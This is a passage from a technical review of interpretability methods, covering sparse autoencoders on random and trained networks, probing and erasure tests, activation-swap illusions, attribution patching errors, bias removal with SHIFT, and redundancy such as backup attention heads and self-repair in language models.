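Why would a random network have describable latents at all? Part of the answer may be simple algebra. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where *z* is a list of feature values, nearly all zero, and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into

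Wx = (WD)z

The layer changes only the directions and not the list *z*, so an autoencoder has much the same sparse structure to find after the layer as before it. Text has such structure from the start because each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. Real layers are also nonlinear, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can add sparse structure. When they passed unstructured noise through a random two-layer network, an autoencoder could encode the output almost as sparsely as the output for structured inputs. They did not determine whether the sparse structure in the transformers comes mainly from the text or from the random layers.

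The latents of the randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models the latents of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The explanation scores do not reflect this difference, because an explanation such as "active on the word *widely*" is easy to write and check.

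The experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that a feature can have a high explanation score even if no training produced it and no task requires it. It does not show that a single-token latent is incidental in a trained model, which needs the current word to predict the next. Heap and colleagues also explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

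Later comparisons suggest that the failure depends on the measure used. In *SAEBench* (2025), a linear classifier reached 94% accuracy on the activations of a trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 84% on those of a randomly initialised one, so most of what the classifier could detect was present without training the model. Autoencoders for the trained model did better on most tests that used known labels, but only slightly better on explanation scores. Autoencoders for the random model did better on one test, which measures how selectively latents affect classifiers for particular categories.

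*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the model's raw dimensions instead of using an autoencoder. Across three language models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and from 0.60 to 0.68 with random ones. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral. So not every method finds convincing features in a random network. The random networks seem to score above 0.5 because similarities between input embeddings survive the random layers, which is consistent with the algebra above.

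Another way to separate the two cases is to train the autoencoder several times. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only their random starting weights. They counted two latents from different runs as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated this on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high explanation scores.

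In the trained model, stable latents also mattered more to the output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active. Removing even a large number of unstable latents worsened next-word prediction only modestly, and much less than removing the stable ones did.

A feature's stability across runs does not show that the network uses it. An incidental feature with a strong direction of its own, such as x₃ in the six-unit network, would presumably reappear in every run. Unstable latents are also not necessarily irrelevant. Those from different runs lay in much the same region of activation space, and Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by confining 20 of 100 ground-truth features to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the plane each time but divided it up differently. In a related check,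 Korznikov and colleagues compare the autoencoders themselves with random baselines.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides the comparison most relevant to the argument about activations. It measures how much each latent before a part of the network affects each latent after it. These effects were always much sparser in trained models than in randomised ones, meaning that each output latent depended strongly on fewer input latents. This held even for ordinary autoencoders, and more so for autoencoders trained to make the connections sparse. Yet the two kinds of autoencoder had very similar explanation scores. In this case, measuring the effects between latents revealed structure that only training creates and that descriptions of the latents did not show.

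### Used features that take up little of the activations

Activations can also make a used feature look negligible. The clearest case is Lampinen and colleagues' networks that computed an easy property and a hard one, each with its own output. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), found that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. A dictionary could therefore explain 90% of the variance and omit the hard property completely. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, so they could have missed several features that each account for as little as the hard property did.

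The network's representation of the hard property was weak but fully functional. The researchers took the difference between the activations predicted with a property present and with it absent, and added multiples of this difference to the activations for each input. This let them flip the network's answer for either property on every input without changing its answer for the other. The hard property needed a smaller change because its two values lay closer together. Simplifying the activations affected the two properties much less evenly. With only the top two principal components left, the network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than guessing on the hard one. It needed at least four components to recover the hard property.

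Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still dominated. A network can also build a hard property from different intermediate steps, so the property has more possible representations and its variance is spread over more dimensions. Properties present in 10% of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network computed both perfectly.

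Lampinen and colleagues point out that correcting for this bias by giving extra weight to low-variance directions would add a great deal of noise. Their simple network has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect its behaviour, and the rest are irrelevant. The bias is also too inconsistent to subtract. In some image classifiers, shape took up the most variance even though colour was easier to learn, and some combinations of training settings slightly favoured the hard property in the bit-list networks.

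There is no general guarantee that the features a system uses will be readable from its internal states. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, and every intermediate result is meaningless to anyone without the key. Nobody suggests that ordinary training produces anything like it.

Intervention tests have the same problem if researchers choose what to test by looking for strong signals. Someone who examined only the top two components of the easy-and-hard network would find the easy property, test it and correctly conclude that the network uses it. That test would not reveal a second property. They would notice the omission only when they tried to account for everything the network does and could not explain its other output.

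## Testing which features a task depends on

Researchers have four main ways to test a candidate feature. The table lists them roughly in order of how much a positive result shows.

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result shows | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to predict the feature from the activations | The feature is readable | Probe an untrained network |
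| Erasure | Remove the feature and measure performance again | The task depends on something the erasure removed | Erase equally many random directions |
| Swap | Give the feature the value it has on another input | Changing this part of the activations can change the answer in the predicted way | Swap only the part of the direction that later layers read |
| Keep-only | Remove everything except the chosen features | The chosen features are enough for the task | Keep an equally large random set |

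The order is only rough because a set of features can be sufficient without being necessary.

### Probing and erasing

This kind of erasure test goes back to *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared what a probe can read from BERT with what BERT needs to predict words. They tested six grammatical properties on the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. To erase a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and projected the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use. They repeated this with new classifiers, each trained on the projected activations, until the classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common value.

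Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, largely because the words were visible in the input. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
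| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The network clearly uses the coarse part of speech, since erasing it lowered task accuracy by 32 percentage points, while erasing 264 random directions lowered it by about 4. Probes could easily read phrase boundaries, but erasing them did not lower task accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property lowered task accuracy.

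The random control matters most for grammatical role. Erasing this property removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves little information of any kind. Erasing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, both kinds of erasure left accuracy at 4.7%. The results are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that grammatical role is important for word prediction. Hiding the words also changed the result for phrase boundaries, where erasure now lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

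Erasing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, the researchers supplied the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical role, where it reached only 74%. Erasing grammatical role must therefore have removed other information as well.

If erasing a property doesn't hurt performance, the network may still use the property elsewhere. For example, BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Erasure also removes only what a linear classifier can read, so a later layer might still use the property in a nonlinear form. Removing random directions is a rather lenient control, because they may carry less of the activations' variance than the directions a classifier uses.

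### Swapping a feature's value

A swap tests a more specific prediction than erasure does. If a direction *v* of length 1 carries a feature, then giving input B the value from input A should make the network answer as though B had A's value. The new activations are

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

A successful swap can still mislead. In the six-unit network, h₅ is one of two units that normally cancel, and changing it alone produced an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues measured this problem in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. It does this by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second.

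They looked for a direction carrying this order both in the hidden neurons of an MLP block, which processes each position in the text separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. In each, they trained a direction so that swapping along it would reverse the model's preference as strongly as possible. The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's average lead over the wrong one, measured in log-probability. A reduction of more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead on average.

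| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP block nearly halved the lead, yet swapping the entire block slightly increased it. This happened because the block's 3,072 neurons write into only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. If the network used the trained direction, removing the part that lies in those dimensions should make little difference, but doing so eliminated most of the effect. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

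The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Its disconnected part was the component that three attention heads, already known to copy the correct name, do not read. The direction was also close to the one those heads' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78).

Swaps can produce the same illusion for facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, swapping along a single direction could make the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole block changed almost nothing. This may explain why some methods of editing a fact work even on layers that do not seem to store it.

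A direction trained to produce an effect can also overfit, and Makelov and colleagues found this to be a concern when the training sentences used few names. Testing the direction on new names and sentence patterns guards against overfitting but does not rule out the illusion, since the MLP direction in the table passed that test.

### Keeping only the chosen features

A keep-only test asks whether a set of features can account for the network's performance. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used one to study how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs. They represented the activations with sparse autoencoders, selected the latents with the largest effects on the choice of verb, and set everything else to its average. If *m* measures the model's preference for the correct verb, the share of performance that a set *C* preserves is

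(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average. This baseline matters because even a model with no information about the current sentence may prefer one verb.

About 100 parts preserved most of the performance in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. When the researchers selected individual neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to preserve half the performance. Removing only a few of the chosen parts from the otherwise intact model eliminated performance.

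The comparison with neurons is biased toward the latents, though, because the "parts" include the autoencoders' errors (what the latents fail to reconstruct), and a single error term can carry a great deal of information. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, where the latents respond to specific words, and these differ between the examples used to select the parts and those used to test them. The results show that a small set of latents is important for the task, but not that those latents alone can perform it.

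### Estimating ablation from gradients

Running the network once for every candidate soon becomes too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing each of them from just two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For a part with value *a* and replacement value *a′*, the estimate is

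estimated change in M = (a′ − a) · ∇M

where *M* is the output measure and ∇M is the rate at which it changes as *a* changes. Setting *a′* to zero gives an estimate of zero ablation.

This estimate treats the output as a straight-line function of *a*, which fails badly when a later step is saturated. Attention heads, for example, use the softmax function to turn scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one score changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* is the score's lead over the others combined. Suppose a replacement lowers *s* from 10 to −2. The weight falls from almost 1 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the curve's slope at *s* = 10 is only 0.000045, so the estimated change is −0.0005, and an important head would look irrelevant. The estimate can also be too large. Raising *s* from 0 to 10 increases the weight by 0.5, but the estimated increase is 2.5, even though a weight can never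 exceed 1.

Saturation can also hide a redundant feature. In the six-unit network, the cap makes the gradient for each copy of x₂ zero whenever x₂ is 1. The estimated effects of removing each copy therefore add up to zero, although removing both lowers the output by 1.

Another error arises when a part affects the output along several routes whose effects partly cancel. If its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect through later layers is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and a total of 0.1, which is ten times too small.

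Kramár and colleagues address saturation by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the steps after it. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then check the highest-ranked parts by actually replacing them. These checks remove false positives but cannot find an important part that the estimates ranked low, so the researchers also replace random groups of the remaining parts and look for any large effect.

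Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the error comes mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network. They estimate it with a second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and *H* describes how the gradient changes. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

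In the softmax example, the score is 6, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. Adding the second-order term once only moves the estimate from −0.0005 to −0.004, while the true value is −0.88. Dividing the change into six equal steps and applying the correction at each one gives −0.95. Zhang and Wang report that a five-step version reduced errors by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They leave open how much extra error the nonlinear step inside a sparse autoencoder adds.

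Marks and colleagues compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of ablating latents. The simple estimate was accurate in most places but too low in some of the earliest layers. They therefore averaged gradients at ten points between the original and replacement values, which was more accurate but took more computation.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The same researchers used these estimates to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong feature. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Because gender predicted profession perfectly, the classifier could not learn from the labels which of the two to use.

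Their method is called SHIFT. Applied to this classifier, it has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with large effects.
2. Have a person examine these latents and judge which are irrelevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final linear layer on the same biased data.

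The first step selected 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers judged 55 and 43 of these irrelevant, respectively, including many that respond to gendered names and pronouns. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

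| Measure | Original | Random latents removed | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9% | 61.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4% | 24.4% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9% | 82.3% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
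| Gemma: worst group | 18.2% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The original classifiers were better at identifying gender than profession. SHIFT removed almost all of their dependence on gender, and with retraining they performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The retraining data still rewarded the use of gender, so the remaining activations evidently made profession much easier to use than gender.

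Removing random latents is an easy control to beat, since most latents are inactive on any given biography. A harder comparison uses the balanced data to choose the latents most responsible for the gender bias. SHIFT matched that method's accuracy on profession in Pythia and was about 5 points lower in Gemma. Choosing neurons in the same way worked much worse, leaving gender accuracy at 73% in Pythia and 84% in Gemma, because the neurons that carried gender also helped to identify the profession, while the autoencoders had separated the two features.

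In this experiment, the classifier used gender on the training data, but using it was harmful on the balanced data. The effect estimates could show that the classifier used gender, but a person had to decide that it should not. SHIFT therefore depends on latents that people can interpret. In Gemma, the researchers excluded latents that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text, because these can have large effects but are hard to interpret.

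### Grading autoencoders against supervised features

SHIFT tests whether removing latents helps with one practical problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) wanted a more general benchmark for autoencoders. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, they returned to the two-names task in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had found that the model uses three properties: the repeated name, the other name and their order.

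They first built a dictionary using the known values of these properties. The vector for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the three vectors that apply to a prompt to the overall average gives an approximation â of its activation *a*. They then applied three tests to groups of attention heads that perform the task together:

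- For *sufficiency*, they replaced *a* with â and measured how much of the correct name's lead remained.
- For *necessity*, they removed what the dictionary captures, leaving the average activation plus the error a − â, and compared the damage with that of mean ablation.
- For *editing*, they subtracted one property's vector and added another, such as "Mary" for "John". The edit succeeded if the model gave the same answer as when they inserted the real activation from a prompt with the changed name.

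The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, so it could serve as a standard for autoencoders. The first two tests apply to an autoencoder directly. The third, editing, is harder because nobody knows in advance which latents represent "Mary", and different latents might represent the name in different contexts. The researchers therefore searched for the pair of latents, one to remove and one to add, that brought the activation closest to the target.

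An autoencoder could pass this editing test without separating the properties. Like the dictionary of eggs and cubes, it might have one latent for every combination of the two names and their order, which would take about 100,000 latents. Replacing one latent with another would then overwrite all three properties at once. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. If *b* is the autoencoder's constant term and latent *i* contributes zᵢdᵢ, its share is

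zᵢdᵢ · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖²

These shares add up to 1. A good edit changes the answer correctly while removing about as much as the supervised edit does.

Standard autoencoders trained only on prompts from the task did well on sufficiency and necessity but much worse than the supervised dictionary on editing. Together, their latents preserved what the model needed but did not divide it into properties that the researchers could change one at a time. Two newer designs came close to the supervised dictionary on editing. One of them, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest latent activations. Autoencoders whose dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so the success depended on learning those directions.

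The best results came under favourable conditions. The researchers set TopK to use three latents at a time, matching the three properties they already knew about, and trained it only on prompts from the task. Training on general web text is more realistic for studying a model whose features are unknown, but standard autoencoders trained that way did poorly on sufficiency and necessity and even worse on editing. The benchmark also requires researchers to identify a task's properties in advance, which is much easier for sentences built from templates than for open-ended text.

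### Small effects that add up

When there are thousands of features and no list of the relevant properties, researchers often rank features by their individual effects. Fel, Béthune and colleagues did this in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) for 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Each class's score is a linear function of these features, so the gradient estimate of the effect of zeroing one is exact. They defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to a class score. This measures use imperfectly, because a feature that raised every class's score equally would seem important without ever changing the answer.

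They also measured complexity by checking how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from earlier layers. Simple features, such as the colours of grass and sky, could be predicted from early layers, while complex ones, such as insect legs and whiskers, could be predicted only from layers near the end of the network. After the first of 90 passes through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, the complex features were generally less important, and the most important 1% of features had become simpler.

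A researcher who kept only the most important features would therefore discard many of the complex ones. But when Fel and colleagues progressively removed the most complex features, the classifier's performance fell noticeably. They call these "support features", which individually matter little but together matter a great deal. If 100 features each add 0.05 to the correct class's score, removing one will rarely change the answer, but removing all of them lowers the score by 5. Support features are not copies of one another, because each makes its own small contribution.

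## Redundant features: copies, backups and split latents

A feature can also seem unimportant because something else supplies the same information. Researchers use the word "redundancy" for at least three such situations:

- *Redundant cues* are properties of the input that each predict the right answer, such as the colour and the shape of a banana.
- *Redundant parts* are neurons, attention heads or other pieces of a network that carry the same feature.
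- *Split latents* are several entries of a learned dictionary that together stand for one feature.

Redundant cues exist in the data and redundant parts exist in the network, but the method creates split latents. An autoencoder may have fifty latents for a feature even when the network has only one copy of it.

### Redundant cues in the input

In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) filtered ImageNet photographs to keep one band of spatial frequencies at a time, then trained a network on each band. Low frequencies describe broad patches of light and colour, while high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. Every network was more than 60% accurate, compared with 0.1% for guessing. People could not recognise the pictures in one high-frequency band, but a network trained on them was still right 65% of the time.

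Two networks that are each right on more than 60% of the test images must both be right on more than 20%, so at least some photographs contain enough evidence in either band. Ramesh and colleagues found similar patterns in judging depth and motion from video and in identifying bird species by song. Even the least variable directions carried some information. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 5 of the 3,072 principal components account for 90% of the variance, but a network trained only on the components with the least variance reached 20% accuracy, twice the rate of guessing.

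They also estimated how much information about the label two bands share, taking this to be the smaller of the amounts each band provides alone. That formula would count two independent, informative cues as redundant, so the accuracy figures are better evidence.

A network may learn only some of the redundant cues in its data, so redundancy in the data does not guarantee that the network has redundant parts. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on full photographs and removed the frequencies below 30 only at test time, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The filtered pictures looked unlike anything in the training set, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the network could not classify them from the high frequencies alone, although other networks had learned to do so. The low frequencies vary far more than the high ones, whose weak signal takes many more training steps to fit. Hermann and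 Lampinen saw a similar preference in AlexNet, which learned colour and neglected an equally predictive shape.

### Neurons that share the work

A wide layer can carry one feature in many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each carry a feature *f* plus some independent noise, and the next layer averages them. Averaging divides the variance of the noise by 100, so the duplicates are useful together although no single one matters much. If we ignore the noise and *f* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, zero-ablating one neuron changes the output from *f* to 0.99*f*, a mean squared error of 0.0001. Zero-ablating all 100 gives an error of 1, which is 100 times the sum of the separate errors.

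By contrast, in a layer of 100 independent features that each contribute a variance of 0.01 to the output, removing one feature gives an error of 0.01 and removing all of them gives an error of 1, so the separate errors add up exactly. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects can therefore be a sign of duplication, but only on some measures, because the changes in the output itself add up in both layers.

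A more direct check is to delete 99 of the neurons and multiply the output of the remaining one by 100. This restores *f*, with more noise, if the neurons are duplicates, but it does not restore the original output if they carry independent features.

### Backup heads

Those 100 neurons all work all the time, but other parts of a network contribute little until something else fails. The best-known examples are in GPT-2 small, where *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how the model performs the two-names task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Backup name mover heads don't normally copy the name, but they take over when researchers knock out the regular ones.

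*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this handover. In the intact model, the correct name leads the other by an average of 2.57 in log-probability, or odds of about 13 to 1. Removing the three main name mover heads lowers the lead only to 2.29, or about 10 to 1, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

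To check that the backups cause the recovery, the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57 but was still about 1.7, so other parts of the model must also help keep the correct name ahead.

Ablating one part at a time may be unable to reveal a backup even in principle. Take three units that all equal the input *x*, which is 0 or 1:

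p = b = n = x

output = p + ReLU(b − p − ½) + 0·n

In the intact network, the ReLU always receives −½, so *b* contributes nothing. Units *b* and *n* have the same activations and zero gradients, and removing either one doesn't change the output. But if we set *p* to zero, the output for x = 1 falls only to ½, and that half comes from *b*. Removing *b* as well lowers the output to 0, while removing *n* still has no effect.

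Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen and base their method on it. They ablate each head once in the intact model and once after removing a set of heads already known to matter, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On the two-names task, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when heads were ranked by ordinary single ablations and 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

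The method does less well elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the agreement averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. A researcher also has to know the main heads before looking for their backups.

### Compensation without a copy

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout might explain the backup heads. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so the network does better if it has backups. *The Hydra Effect* found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

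In that experiment, the researchers ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, and measured how much every later layer directly added to the score of the model's top answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes added more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. Ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to the score would then lower the score by only about 3.

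Only the later attention layer looks like a backup in this experiment. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score and a later block subtracts 70% of whatever it receives, leaving 3. Removing the head lowers the score by only 3, to 0. The later block compensates for the other 7 by subtracting less, but nothing else in the network supplies the answer. In the Chinchilla model, the MLP blocks' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

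Rescaling can also make one part seem to compensate when another is removed. Language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before reading the output from it. If two parts write vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles, the total has length 5. Rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the first part's vector to 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second part, the first part's vector is rescaled to 3/3 = 1. Its contribution to the output has grown by two-thirds, although the part still writes the same vector.

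According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced it partly to rescaling and partly to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have one main mechanism, in which later parts of the intact model already oppose the main signal and ablation only reduces that opposition.

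They tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it carries no information about the verdict, and at −1 it indicates the opposite verdict. For each later part, they fitted a straight line:

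contribution = c + γλ

A backup that switches on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

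These results cover two narrow tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. A negative slope also does not rule out a backup. A part with c = 1 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 normally and 1 when the main signal carries no information. It responds gradually, but it supports the right answer without the main signal, so it must get relevant information from elsewhere. A part with c = 0 and the same slope contributes −0.5 normally and nothing without the main signal, so only the first part holds a spare copy. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured look more like the first part, since their contribution was already positive in the intact model.

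*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, one after another. The backup response grew, while the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost no effect. They then left the retrieval heads in place and blocked only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads contributed more to the answer, as expected if they react to that input. The backup heads hardly responded, so the loss of direct input does not explain why they take over.

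### Two parts that predict a bracket

The result of comparing a joint ablation with the sum of single ablations can depend on the scale used. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example from a language model with 67 million parameters. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The two strongest direct influences on this prediction are small pieces of the weights, one in the last MLP block and one in the block before it. The table shows the effect of removing them, using natural logarithms and summing the falls before rounding.

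| Removed | Probability of ">" | Fall in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | – | – | – |
| Part in the last block | 0.158 | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.86 |
| Part in the block before | 0.243 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.32 |
| Both parts | 0.046 | 0.50 | 2.48 | 3.22 |
| Sum of the single falls | – | 0.69 | 2.05 | 3.19 |

In probability, the joint fall is smaller than the sum of the separate falls, as if each part were useful only with the other. In log-probability, it is larger than the sum, as if each part could compensate for the loss of the other. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), it about equals the sum, as if the parts worked independently.

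Probability is a poor scale for this comparison, because the falls from removing each part alone add up to 0.69, but the probability was only 0.547 to begin with. Log-odds is a more natural baseline, because a part that only adds to the score of ">" shifts its log-odds by exactly that amount, whatever the other parts do. But the match in log-odds does not prove that these two parts are independent. The earlier one also seems to feed into the later one, so removing it should weaken the later one and make the joint fall smaller than the sum. Some compensation elsewhere may have offset this.

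On any of these scales, neither part is fully redundant, since removing either one cuts the probability by more than half. Removing both shifts the model's prediction to other delimiters, such as ")". The two parts therefore seem to help the model choose the right kind of bracket, while other parts track that something is open.

The result is clearer for the attention layers that bring in information about the "<". Removing the relevant outputs of one layer lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015, and removing those of the next layer lowers it to 0.02. Neither layer can make up for the loss of the other, and the second partly depends on the first's output.

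### Too many combinations to test

A complete search for redundant parts would have to test every set of parts, and the number of sets doubles with each part added. This is impossible even for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which form 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. There are only 10,296 pairs, but testing pairs could miss an arrangement like the one in the two-names task, where eight heads back up three main ones. Even if a researcher already knows the three main heads, there are about 3 trillion ways to choose eight heads from the other 141.

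Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from the known heads. Their method needs two runs of the model per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. The interaction between two parts is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects, and larger sets have similar terms. When a set is removed, a head's effect changes by the sum of all its interactions with members of that set. One comparison therefore measures the total, but it does not show which members matter, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

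Another method, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, estimates which parts matter on each input, removes random combinations of the rest, wholly or partly, and checks whether the output changes. Random removal is unlikely to expose a feature with many copies. If each part has an even chance of being removed, a feature with eight copies loses all of them in one trial out of 256, and a feature with twenty copies in about one out of a million. The method therefore also searches for harmful combinations, using gradients to adjust how much of each part is removed until the output is as wrong as the search can make it, though it can still miss a harmful combination.

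In the bracket example, the number of parts kept depended heavily on the test. When the researchers removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts at once, the 14 that remained were enough to predict ">". Those 14 failed completely when the researchers searched for combinations of the other parts that would do harm if left in. A set chosen to withstand such a search had 158 parts.

### One feature, several latents

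A sparse autoencoder can make a feature look redundant even when the network has only one copy of it. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows. Suppose a network represents an opening bracket as 1 along one direction. The surrounding text shifts the activation by 0.5 along a perpendicular direction, giving (1, 0.5) in computer code and (1, −0.5) in prose. The two cases are equally common.

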